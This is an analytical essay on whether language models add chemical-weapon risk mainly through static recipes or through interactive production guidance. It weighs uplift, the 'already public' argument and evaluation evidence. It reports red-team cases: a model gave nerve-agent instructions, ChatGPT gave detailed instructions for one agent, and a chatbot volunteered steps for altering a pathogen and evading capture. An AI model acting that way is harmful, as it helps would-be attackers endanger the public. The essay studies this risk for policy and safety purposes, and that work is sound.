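# Chemical Weapon Recipes and Production Guidance from Language Models: Which One Drives the Risk

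## Chemical weapons, language models and the two concerns

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical used, or intended for use, to kill or injure by poisoning. Armies used such weapons on a large scale in the First World War, and almost every state has since renounced them by treaty. According to *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. The weapons could still return, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, names state-sponsored programmes, terrorist or other criminal groups, and lone individuals as possible sources. A state can hire chemists, so the worry about language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, centres on groups and individuals who cannot.

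### What the law counts as a chemical weapon

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, gives the legal definition of a chemical weapon. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. A precursor is any chemical that reacts at any stage in the production of a toxic chemical. Both count as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and keeps only the types and amounts that fit it. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including riot control.

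The ban therefore attaches to the purpose and not to the substance. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, from a specialist website on disarmament, describes prohibition as the treaty's default: every use of a toxic chemical is forbidden unless it falls under one of the permitted purposes. Chlorine is the standard illustration. Industry uses it lawfully in huge amounts and it appears on none of the treaty's lists, yet chlorine that someone intends for poisoning people is a chemical weapon. Splitting a weapon into parts does not help its owner either, since, according to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, each component counts as a chemical weapon whether or not anyone has assembled it. (Everything in the definition is a physical object: chemicals, munitions and devices, and equipment for using them. Written instructions are not in it, whatever other laws may say about spreading them.)

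Purposes are hard to inspect, so the Convention also has three schedules, lists of toxic chemicals and precursors subject to declaration and inspection. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* assigns chemicals to these schedules by weighing their danger against their ordinary usefulness. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states have developed or used as weapons, along with close relatives and some precursors. It includes the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, including phosgene, a choking gas used in the First World War. According to the annex, the schedules do not define chemical weapons, so an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone means to poison people with it.

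The OPCW, based in The Hague, runs this system. Member states declare their relevant chemicals and plants to it, and its inspectors check the declarations. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, and the organisation also investigates reports of chemical weapon use. Each government handles licensing and policing within its own country.

Little of this covers software. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers, acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The working group recommends that the organisation monitor the field, discuss the treaty with companies that sell chemistry software, and list signs of misuse for national authorities to watch for.

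### The stages of an attack

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, divide the development of a weapon into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. With the decision that comes before and the secrecy that has to last throughout, an attack looks roughly like this:

- Intent: someone decides to harm people, and decides that a chemical is the way to do it.
- Finding a method: the person settles on an agent and learns how chemists make it.
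- Obtaining materials: the person gets hold of chemicals and equipment, some of which are under legal control.
- Production: the person makes enough of the agent, pure enough to work, without being the first casualty.
- Delivery: the agent reaches people in a harmful amount.
- Avoiding detection: at every one of these points a supplier, a neighbour, an accomplice or the police may notice.

Failure at any stage ends the attempt or reduces its scale. This happened in part to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995.

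Bajema and Zarka complain that much of the literature leaves out intent. Conventional weapons are usually easier to acquire, use and control, so a person who wants to cause harm needs a reason to prefer a chemical. They add that the same actor has rarely had both the will and the ability to build weapons of mass destruction. Their study is based on a year of surveys, interviews and a workshop with weapons specialists, so its findings are informed opinion about a thin historical record. It offers little evidence about how a new tool might change people's minds about what is feasible.

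The OPCW working group lists what has historically held back the illicit production of highly toxic chemicals. It puts first the need for tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained by practice that its holder cannot fully put into words, followed by the need for access to precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains. The list does not include ignorance of the published method, but the working group warns that AI tools for planning chemical syntheses can lower the technical barrier to finding a workable route.

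### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. The model can recall facts and phrases that recur in the training text, sometimes word for word. It also learns general patterns, such as how a cause relates to its effect or how an explanation changes when the listener is a beginner, because memory alone would predict unfamiliar text poorly. These patterns let it respond to questions that no document in its training text contains. Each time the model writes, it takes the whole conversation so far as input, so if a user reports that a step went wrong, the next answer is based partly on that report. After this initial training, developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which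 turns it into an assistant and also teaches it to refuse some requests.

Chemists already make use of this flexibility. In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) review models that can solve tasks they were not directly trained on and can cope with the small, messy datasets common in chemistry. They also warn that chemistry seems to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, including how to troubleshoot and anticipate problems. Models learn from what people have written down, which leaves out much of this knowledge.

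A fluent answer can also be wrong. Bajema and Zarka argue that using the output of public models takes real expertise, because someone without it may not be able to tell accurate guidance from a plausible mistake. Models have improved a good deal since they made this argument in September 2025, which weakens it, but it still has some force because the people who need the most help are also the least able to notice an error.

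### Uplift, baseline and novice

Researchers usually express the danger as uplift: the increase in a person's chance of success, or in the harm they can do, compared with what they could manage without the model. The tools they would have anyway, such as search engines, books or older models, make up the baseline. For the chance of success,

uplift = P(success with the model and the baseline tools) − P(success with the baseline tools alone).

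Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 2 in 100 people would succeed with the baseline tools alone and 3 in 100 would succeed if they also had a model. The uplift is one percentage point, which is also a 50 per cent relative increase. Reporting only one of these figures can make the result sound negligible or alarming.

The choice of baseline can matter just as much. A model that explains the same things as a library book gives a lot of uplift compared with having no resources, but almost none compared with having access to a library. Once anyone can download a capable model for free, that model becomes part of the baseline, so the next one will show less uplift even though the person's total ability has increased.

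The person in question is often a novice, someone with a basic technical education but no experience of the work. Sources define the term differently, which matters because a chemistry graduate who has never made a toxic agent and an office worker who has not been in a laboratory since school are likely to need different help. AI companies' policies call for stronger safeguards at certain capability thresholds, some of which refer to novices. Bajema and Zarka reserve the word "uplift" for help to less skilled people and use "raising the ceiling" when a model makes experts more capable. In most testing, "uplift" covers both.

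### Recipes and guidance

The concern about recipes is that a model will give out a description, the same for every reader, of how to make an agent that has already been developed. The concern about guidance is that a model will help a particular person with planning, acquisition, production, troubleshooting or use, adapting to their situation for as long as the work lasts.

One conversation could contain both a recipe and production guidance, but they help with different stages of an attack. A recipe mainly helps someone find a method. Guidance can help with all the later stages, and its content depends on what the person has, what they lack and what they have just got wrong.

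Public debate tends to run them together. The brief by Chaudhry and Klein, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, has a heading about increased access to dangerous information. Under it comes help with obtaining materials and with hiring people for parts of the work. Those are jobs to get done, and nobody could look them up as facts. The distinction matters once the brief turns to remedies. It proposes keeping hazardous information out of the text on which developers train models, which might stop a recipe and would do little about a model that can reason its way through a practical problem. It also proposes testing whether models can deceive people or place illegal orders, which has nothing to do with recipes at all. (The experiment that the brief describes in support, in which students without a technical background questioned chatbots for an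 hour, was about pandemic pathogens. It says nothing direct about chemicals.)

### The design of new agents

Recipes and guidance both apply to chemical agents that already exist. A third concern, that AI will be used to invent new ones, is best known from *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022). Two members of the team worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses software to search for drug molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they presented the work at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on research that might pose security threats, and later briefed the White House science office. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the project as a thought experiment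 that turned into a computational proof.

The team showed that a drug-discovery program, with its settings changed, could generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical warfare agents. The output was a list of candidate structures, and the study did not show that anyone could make any of them or that they would work as weapons. Chaudhry and Klein nonetheless write of "thousands of novel chemical weapons", which the Convention's definition does not support because a structure on a screen is not yet a chemical. The program was also not a chatbot, and it could not talk anyone through a laboratory problem.

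New agents matter for arms control. The OPCW working group notes that thousands of potential analogues of known agents may lie outside the current controls, and suggests that the organisation use similar software to find the worrying ones first. The concern looks weaker for attacks by small groups. The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed often objected that analysts expect too much novelty from bad actors, when most non-state groups stick to methods that others have tried. Someone who chose a new molecule would still face every later stage of the attack, without anyone's earlier experience to draw on.

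### Chemical and biological weapons

Governments and AI developers usually assess chemical and biological weapons together, often under the label CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). This is reasonable because both kinds of weapon draw on laboratory science with widespread legitimate uses, and a model that can help a student with a failed experiment in one field can probably do so in the other. The law also overlaps. Toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms, count as both chemical and biological weapons when someone uses them in violation of the Convention, and Schedule 1 lists two of them, ricin and saxitoxin.

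The main difference between chemical and biological weapons is that a chemical agent does not reproduce. Its harm grows with the amount an attacker makes and delivers, so ten times the effect takes, very roughly, ten times the successful work. A contagious pathogen can spread without further work by the attacker. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. Not all biological weapons behave this way (anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, and toxins do not multiply), but the possibility of an epidemic makes the worst biological case much larger than the worst chemical one.

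Bajema and Zarka observe that recent writing on AI and weapons concentrates on biology. They attribute this to a fast-moving commercial biotechnology sector with dual-use tools, and to a belief that the science is getting easier. Much of the measured evidence on language models and novices also comes from biological tasks. Findings about how well people follow written advice, or whether they notice a model's mistakes, may apply to chemistry reasonably well. Success rates on a biological procedure apply much less, because the techniques, materials and legal controls are different. Estimates of casualties from a spreading disease do not apply at all, because all the harm in a chemical attack has to come from the quantity produced and delivered.

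## What a recipe from a model adds to what is already public

A recipe for a known agent is the same for every reader, whether it comes from a reference book or a chatbot. If the chatbot's answer depends on what the reader has available or what went wrong in an earlier attempt, it is guidance.

Recipes vary in completeness:

- A bare fact identifies an agent or describes one of its properties. It hardly counts as a recipe, since it leaves out the making.
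- An outline gives the main stages in order and leaves the working details to the reader.
- A full written protocol gives enough detail for a trained chemist to follow it without designing any part of the work.

How much each grade helps depends on the reader. An experienced chemist can often work out a protocol from an outline, so the extra detail mostly saves time. A novice may fail even with the full protocol, because it was written for people who already have laboratory skills. The detail probably helps most for people in between, such as a chemistry graduate who knows the basic techniques but has never planned a synthesis alone.

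Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made a similar distinction when it announced new safeguards in May 2025. The safeguards targeted extended help across a whole weapons project. They were not meant to stop users from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, which was Anthropic's example.

### Why accuracy matters as much as detail

A complete protocol can still be wrong, and each added detail is another chance for error. Suppose a protocol has 20 steps that must all be right, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right. The whole protocol then has about a 36 per cent chance of being right (0.95^20). At 99 per cent per step, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. Real protocols are less simple, because some errors are harmless and others tend to occur together. Even so, the calculation shows that a nearly correct answer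 can be useless, and that a modest gain in a model's reliability can matter a good deal.

A skilled chemist would catch some mistakes in a recipe before starting. A novice may not learn of them even from a failed attempt, because the failure could come from the recipe or from the novice's technique. Access to a model does not remove this problem. The critical review *Novice Uplift?* discusses a study by Zhang and colleagues in which novices attempted biology tasks on a computer. They got 5 per cent right without a model and 17 per cent with one, so most of their answers were wrong either way. These rates are for biology questions and do not carry over to chemistry.

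### The "already public" argument

Many specialists doubt that recipes from chatbots matter much. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing about biological weapons in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that much, perhaps all, of the information is already available to anyone with above-average search skills. When biosecurity experts reported alarming answers from chatbots in April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic likewise replied that the output reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Some AI laws also exclude information that is already public.

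Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The information in the recipe is already public.
2. A model does harm only through what it adds to what a person would have without it.
3. The model's version is no easier to find or use than the public version.

If all three hold, the recipe adds nothing. People who make this argument usually say only that the information is public, which is not enough to establish the conclusion.

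### Whether only the addition counts

The claim that harm depends on what a text adds to public information is the most secure of the three, since it applies the definition of uplift to a text. The fair comparison, though, is with what a person would find without the model. Someone who could find a description after a month of searching may give up after a weekend, and for that person the comparison is with having no description at all.

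A small formula makes this easier to see. Let *q* be the chance that a person ends up with a correct description using the baseline tools, and *m* the chance when they also have a model. Let *s* be the chance that someone with a correct description gets through everything that remains. If nobody succeeds without a correct description, and a fixed text helps with nothing else, then

uplift from a recipe = (*m* − *q*) × *s*.

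With made-up values of 0.9 for *m*, 0.8 for *q* and 0.01 for *s*, the uplift is one in a thousand. If *q* falls to 0.1, the uplift rises to eight in a thousand, and if *s* then rises to 0.5, it reaches 400 in a thousand. Some people say that recipes are already public, which would mean *q* is close to *m*. Others say that laboratory skill is the real obstacle, which would mean *s* is small. Either claim, if true, would keep the uplift low.

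An addition need not be new content. The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data such as a weapon blueprint create what he called a data hazard, and a full protocol fits there. A general idea can create an idea hazard without the details, which is closer to an outline. (A protocol with a fatal error in it falls outside his definition, because the definition covers only true information.)

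Bostrom's third category, the attention hazard, bears most directly on public recipes. It arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea, even one already in the open literature. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to search through, and pointing out the promising ones shortens that search. Bostrom therefore thought it a mistake to assume that repeating public information can do no further harm. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, because an adversary may infer that it is valuable.

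This shows that repeating public information can do some harm, but not that the harm is large. Bostrom said that he was cataloguing hazards without trying to establish how common or serious they are. The attention hazard looks modest for recipes, because someone who asks how to make a named agent has already noticed it. The hazard is greater when a model suggests which agent to choose, or when the press widely reports that chatbots give out nerve-agent instructions.

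### The Progressive case and the meaning of "public"

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months working out the design from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified documents. The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. The government disputed this, and also argued that it could restrict even public information if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

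In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the federal judge, Warren (1979), granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the article. He found that it contained vital concepts that were not public. Other parts had appeared in scattered sources, but the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in print. The public literature suggested several possible designs, but none of it correctly described the type the United States used. Warren also noted that it takes skill to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions.

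He did not think that Morland had written a do-it-yourself guide. A hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of capable scientists, so the likely beneficiary was a medium-sized country that could avoid some dead ends and build one sooner. To show how much a dead end can delay research, he described French physicists of the late 1930s who left an elementary point about chain reactions out of their equation. No nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. If specialists can miss a basic error for that long, a novice is unlikely to spot one in a faulty protocol.

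Other experts thought there was far less to protect. In affidavits that the magazine reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, they put the basic secret at eleven lines of the manuscript and suggested that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents and ordinary reasoning. Events largely proved them right. Parker (2009) recounts that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in his own letter, which another newspaper published. The government gave up, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and Morland's article came out in November 1979. The Argonne physicists also complained that by fighting the article, the government had in effect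 confirmed that Morland's design was right.

So "each part is public" does not imply "the whole is public". A compilation can be worth more than its sources, especially when it tells the reader which of several published versions is correct. But the case also suggests that when one outsider can put the pieces together, others can too, and that stopping a single copy buys time at best. (Warren decided on written affidavits, without cross-examination, and the government dropped the case before a higher court had ruled on his reasoning.)

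The comparison with chemical weapons holds only partly. In early 1979, the five countries that had the hydrogen bomb all guarded its design. The best-known chemical agents are decades old, and other people compiled descriptions of some of them long ago, so they are roughly as public as Morland's design was after he published it. For less familiar agents and methods, the public record may be as scattered as the one he started from.

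A model's knowledge also differs somewhat from the public record. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on the model's training, abilities and risks, lists public web pages among the training data, along with non-public material from outside companies, paid contractors and users who agreed to share their data. Nothing in that list suggests weapons secrets, but because some of the data is non-public, nobody can assume that everything a language model produces is somewhere on the web.

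### Whether the model's version is easier to use

The claim that a model's version is no easier to find or use is the weakest part of the argument, and OpenAI contradicted it in 2023. Lentzos and colleagues quote the company's GPT-4 system card, which lists the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information as a key risk. This ability could shorten a user's research and put the results into terms a non-expert understands. Three years later, OpenAI was among the companies that cited the public origin of such information as a reason not to worry.

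The clearest advantage of a model is that it gathers scattered sources. It can do in minutes some of what took Morland six months, even for people who lack his persistence. It may also supply some of the right questions. SFist reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, said it answered questions he had not thought to ask. However, his test was about a pathogen, and much of what disturbed him was attack planning, which goes well beyond a recipe. Gathering helps less with a familiar chemical agent, because a person who finds an existing compilation doesn't need to collect the sources.

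A model can also help by writing the recipe in plain language. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that, according to OpenAI employees, high-school biology students could follow some of the step-by-step guides that ChatGPT gave to people asking about biological weapons and poisons. But a reader can understand every sentence of a protocol and still be unable to carry it out. Simplifying may also remove a qualification that an expert would have recognised as essential. And if the reader keeps asking for explanations until the text makes sense, that help is guidance, and its benefits should not be credited to the recipe.

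A model might also correct mistakes. Published descriptions can be incomplete or contradict one another, and a model that has learned from many of them may give a better version than a novice would pick. This would raise *m* above *q* even if every source were public. The usual objection is that models also make mistakes, and a novice cannot tell a correction from a new error. In a statement in Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, Alex Sanderford, who leads safety policy and enforcement at Anthropic, drew a related distinction between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. The objection about errors was a good one for early chatbots, but it weakens as models become more reliable, whether or not the information is public.

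A recipe from a model can also save time. Warren thought that delay could be valuable in itself, which makes sense for a country trying to catch up with its rivals, but an attacker without a deadline loses less by waiting. *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction* (The Decoder, 2025) argues that helping an untrained person navigate a public database of virus genetics more quickly would make little material difference to biosecurity. This is plausible for someone determined to continue, but less convincing for someone who would have lost interest during the search. It is hard to know how many would-be attackers drop out at that stage.

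### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

These questions came up together in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The company called the safeguards a precaution and said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It was most concerned about help that was "additive" to what people could already do without language models. Soon after the release, outside testers said they had obtained instructions for a nerve agent from the model that would make production materially easier.

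The forum post *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments* questioned how anyone could know whether a model's recipe adds to what is already public. It noted that comparable descriptions were openly available and started from chemicals that are themselves highly illegal. It said AI companies and evaluators had done a decent job of comparing how much weapons-related information different models give out, but that nobody had established how useful the information was in absolute terms.

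Both sides had a point. The testers had shown that the model could produce a certain kind of text, but that is weak evidence of what a reader could do with it. Similar text did exist elsewhere, as the critic had shown, though the model's version might still have been more accurate or easier to follow. Test scores would not have settled the matter either. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that poor results on biology benchmarks are reassuring while good results are highly ambiguous.

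The post proposed an experiment in which people with little or no training in chemistry or bioengineering would get a budget, access to a model and a harmless task, such as making ibuprofen or growing glowing bacteria. Researchers would see how success varied with the model's ability and the difficulty of the task. The author doubted that a university would permit it, given the danger of untrained people working in a laboratory. A reader answered that Anthropic had already run a similar comparison for biology, using a version of the model without the usual safeguards, and had acknowledged not doing so for chemistry.

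Even the proposed experiment would not isolate the value of a recipe, because participants could go back to the model whenever they got stuck. Isolating it would take three groups: one with only the baseline tools, one that also had a fixed printed protocol, and one with a live model. The difference between the first two groups would measure the recipe's value, and any further gain in the third group would come mostly from guidance.

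Evidence on chemical weapons was still thin in September 2026. In an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessment for its later model Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that as few as three experts may have given feedback on how much the model would help with chemical weapons. Anthropic was assessing whether the model could replace rare expertise for a well-resourced team working on a novel weapon, so the assessment provides little evidence about what a novice could do with a recipe for an old one.

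### When a recipe alone would matter

A recipe from a model helps substantially only if the reader probably would not have found a correct description without it and can manage everything else.

An obscure method could meet the first condition. If the only good account is in a little-read specialist publication, *q* may be close to zero, and a model that reproduces the method correctly adds something new. This is probably uncommon. Most non-state groups prefer methods that others have already tried, according to the experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed. A model also has little to learn from when little has been written about a method, so errors are more likely when the reader has no other source to check against.

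A reader who already has the skill and materials meets the second condition. Even an outline may be enough for such a person, just as Bostrom noted that a general idea may be all a suitably prepared developer needs. But trained chemists are also good at finding and judging published work, which keeps *q* high for the familiar agents. The uplift is greatest for a competent, equipped chemist who wants a method from outside their own field and would not have found it otherwise. Few people fit that description and fewer still want to poison anyone, but one of them could make a lot of progress with a single correct protocol.

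## What guidance through production consists of

Few people have that chemist's skill and equipment. Someone with less of either is likely to get stuck somewhere between the written method and the finished product, and the help they need depends on where they get stuck.

Baking bread is a harmless example of the difference between a recipe and guidance. Suppose a man who has never baked wants a loaf for lunch on Saturday. He has a correct and complete recipe for plain white bread and the phone number of a retired baker who likes to talk.

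### What the baker adds to the card

The baker starts by asking what is in the kitchen. The card's author assumed strong white flour, scales and a full-sized oven. The caller has wholemeal flour, a teacup and a small oven that runs hot. The baker tells him to add more water, because wholemeal flour absorbs more than white, and to check the loaf early because of the hot oven. The card's author could have printed a variant for every kind of kitchen, but the caller would still have had to know which one was his.

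Then the baker puts the steps in order. The card does this too, but it starts with the ingredients on the table, and the caller still has to buy yeast. Lunch is at one, and the loaf needs half an hour of mixing and kneading, two and a half hours to rise, 45 minutes to bake and an hour to cool, so he has to start by a quarter past eight. The shop doesn't open until nine, so he has to buy the yeast on Friday.

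On Saturday morning he rings back with a question. The card tells him to knead until the dough is smooth and elastic, which means something to people who have felt such dough before. The baker tells him to stretch a small piece and to keep kneading if it tears at once. That replaces a judgement he cannot make with a test he can do. (How far words can stand in for practised hands is a dispute of its own. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can put many elements of technical success into words.)

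Two hours later the dough has not risen. The yeast may be dead, the kitchen may be too cold, or he may have put the salt in twice. If the three causes are equally likely and he needs a fresh batch to try each remedy, he will need two more batches on average to find the right one. If the baker asks whether the yeast frothed in warm water and the answer identifies the cause, one is enough. With six possible causes, the average without help rises to three and a half, but a correct diagnosis still reduces it to one. Diagnosis is therefore worth more when the work is complicated, and more still when each failure uses up something that is hard to replace.

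Finally, the baker asks whether the tin fits in the caller's small oven. The caller could easily have checked with a ruler, but he hadn't thought to. Unlike an answer to a follow-up question, the baker's question alerts him to something he didn't know he had missed. A search engine is poor at this because it only responds to queries.

Guidance has five features: it is fitted to one person's means, puts the steps of the whole job in order, includes answers to follow-up questions, identifies faults, and covers matters the person did not think to ask about. The baker can still be wrong, because he works from what the caller tells him. If the caller wrongly reports that the yeast frothed, the diagnosis will be wrong too. Human advisers have given attackers this sort of help at a distance, as an Islamic State contact abroad did for plotters in Sydney in 2017.

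Nearly everything the baker does raises *s* in the formula for a recipe's uplift, which is the chance that a person with a correct description completes everything that remains.

### Technical support over weeks

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew the same distinction in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He wrote that his concern was "not merely fixed or static knowledge". He feared that a model could guide a person of average ability through a complex process that would otherwise go wrong, helping them find and fix problems as they arose. He compared this to technical support for someone who is no good with computers, except that it would probably last for weeks or months.

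He was writing mainly about biology, by far his greatest worry, but said that much of the argument also applied to chemical weapons. His point about having to debug a process applies to chemistry, which also fails in unexplained ways. His time estimate was for a different kind of work, so it does not apply here, and neither do his figures for possible deaths.

The comparison with technical support slightly overstates how much a helper can do. Technical support works well partly because thousands of people have had the same fault, the computer often displays an error message, and a failed fix usually wastes only time. A failed reaction may give the person little to report, and it may injure them. Still, the comparison shows why a novice might succeed with support after failing with a manual, since most people who get a faulty printer working do so without understanding how printers work.

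Amodei worries about this kind of help because people with the skill for mass killing seldom want to do it, while a disturbed loner may want to but lack the skill or discipline. A patient adviser could supply some of both. The best objection, in his view, is that most such people may lack the patience for a process that takes several months even with guidance. This objection applies much more to guidance than to recipes, which a person can read in an evening. Amodei thought impatience was weak protection, because motives change and some terrorists have spent years on a plot.

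His company had made a similar case four months earlier. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) pointed out that the internet is full of contradictory information and that a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck. A sufficiently advanced model might, acting as "a true assistant". An article from GNET, an academic network that studies extremists' use of technology, also listed troubleshooting and diagnosis among the things a model can do for an inexperienced user. These descriptions of what models could contribute come mostly from people thinking about pathogens, and they do not show how often a user would succeed.

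A model also differs from the baker in who might notice the questions. Another GNET article notes that intelligence services have traditionally looked for outward signs such as odd purchases, the movements of trained people or suspicious laboratory work. A person who needed advice had to consult specialist literature or people with laboratory experience, but with a model, that early learning can happen in a private conversation. A human expert may wonder why a stranger keeps asking such questions, and may call the police. Some AI companies watch for misuse of their own services, but nobody does so for a model that runs on the user's own computer. GNET also says that the physical work remains the same.

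### Earlier attempts to list the kinds of help

The distinction between recipes and guidance is older than Amodei's essay. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, set out five ways in which a model might contribute. He wrote it for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in the United States, and meant it to cover every kind of weapon of mass destruction:

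- Brainstorming a production process, which includes breaking it into steps and listing the materials, equipment and expertise it needs.
- Technical assistance, where the user describes a problem, or uploads a picture, video or log file, and the model diagnoses it.
- Writing computer code to test a design or simulate a step in the process.
- Designing parts.
- Sending designs to a manufacturing service, so that someone else makes the parts.

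Stewart thought that brainstorming would add little, since the information was probably already in books and on the web, and that stopping models from doing it would usually be disproportionate. He applied this "already public" argument only to the item on his list that most resembles a recipe. Breaking down the work to suit one person's equipment would already be guidance, though he did not distinguish it from other brainstorming. He described technical assistance differently, giving the example of a person who machines a metal part and asks what caused the flaws in its surface. He also noted that export-control law restricts technical assistance with weapons, so a model that gave it to a foreign national might put its maker in breach.

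The other three items fit chemical weapons less well. Stewart's examples of simulation are missiles and nuclear reactors, where it is essential. Machined parts matter less to a small group trying to make a chemical, but the idea of a model passing work on to others matters a good deal, as the discussion of AI agents below shows. Stewart said that each type of weapon needed separate study.

Some of the framework is now out of date. In February 2024 Stewart found that models could not produce working engineering designs, generally lacked specialist insight, and made so many errors that relying on one for anything critical would be "foolhardy". But he also warned that these limits might disappear quickly, and he expected diagnosis from images soon. Ordinary chatbots now accept photographs. His test for whether any of this matters has held up better. It is whether the model has a new role or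 is repackaging what a person could find online, and in particular whether it can pass on tacit knowledge.

Stewart focused on production, while Ryan Stendall, a chemist who works on AI safety, and his co-authors looked at chemical attacks as a whole. In *The Nonproliferation Review*, they ask how language models might help people reach the "competency threshold" for carrying one out. Bajema (2024), in *Author Interview*, summarises a conversation in which Stendall described chemical weapons as more accessible than nuclear or biological ones and discussed how models could help at various stages of an attack.

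If an attack requires a minimum level of competence, the effect of a model's help depends on how competent the person already is. Suppose, with invented scores, that an attack requires 60 points. A model that adds 30 points to someone with 20 leaves them short, while a model that adds 15 to someone with 50 gets them past the threshold. A separate threshold for each stage is more realistic than a single score, because being good at one stage does not make up for failing at another. An adviser who helps throughout the process might get a person past several thresholds but could still leave them stuck at a later one.

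Stendall's team also tested the models available at the time. According to Bajema, ChatGPT refused to give instructions for some agents but gave detailed, accurate ones for another. The result dates from 2024 or earlier, so it shows that refusals were inconsistent then, not how well the safeguards of late 2026 work. It also concerns recipes rather than production guidance. Writing out a method is a much narrower ability than bringing a person up to the competence an attack requires.

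### The model that volunteered

The best-known account of a model providing information nobody had asked for comes from the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who described it to the *New York Times* in April 2026. According to La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, a Spanish version of the report, an AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. In the summer of 2025, the chatbot explained how to alter a well-known pathogen so that treatments would no longer work, then described how an attacker might release it and avoid being caught. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. He withheld the name of the pathogen, and a confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the chatbot.

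SFist reports that the chatbot provided some of the steps without being asked. This is striking because the user was a microbiologist, and one would expect a specialist to have fewer gaps in his knowledge than a novice. But some of what surprised him concerned planning an attack, including a weakness in a transport system, which a microbiologist has no special reason to have thought about.

The account comes from Relman alone, and outsiders cannot check whether the steps the chatbot volunteered were any good. The AI companies say such output does not enable real-world harm. They may be right, and this does not contradict Relman, who described what the chatbot did and did not claim that it made anyone more able to kill. The content of his conversation has no bearing on chemistry, but the chatbot's habit of volunteering steps probably does carry over, because developers train assistants to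 anticipate what users need, and that training is not specific to biology.

### Cases near the line

A very detailed protocol delivered in one go is still a recipe by the definition used here, because any reader would get the same text. LiFO's *Τα AI chatbots μπορούν να περιγράψουν πώς φτιάχνονται βιολογικά όπλα*, a Greek account of the same *Times* report, mentions a chatbot that gave a long description of how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The description was not wholly accurate, but experts thought it could still help someone with relevant knowledge.

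A longer recipe can do some of what guidance does. The bread card could have a table on the back, with entries such as "if the dough has not risen, check the yeast." Such a table helps with the faults its author foresaw, but the number of entries grows fast. A process with 20 steps, each of which can go wrong in three ways, needs 60 entries for single faults and another 1,710 if two steps can go wrong at once. A table that long would be useless to a beginner, who would not know where to look, whereas an adviser needs to deal only with the faults that occur.

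A single answer written for one person's circumstances is harder to classify. If the caller describes his kitchen in a letter to the baker, and the baker sends back a plan for that kitchen but never writes again, the caller has more than a recipe because the plan fits his means. But he will have no help when something unexpected happens.

Troubleshooting for someone who already has a recipe is entirely guidance, because the model did not supply the recipe. A safeguard that only stops models from printing methods would not prevent this help, and the person may never need to ask for a method.

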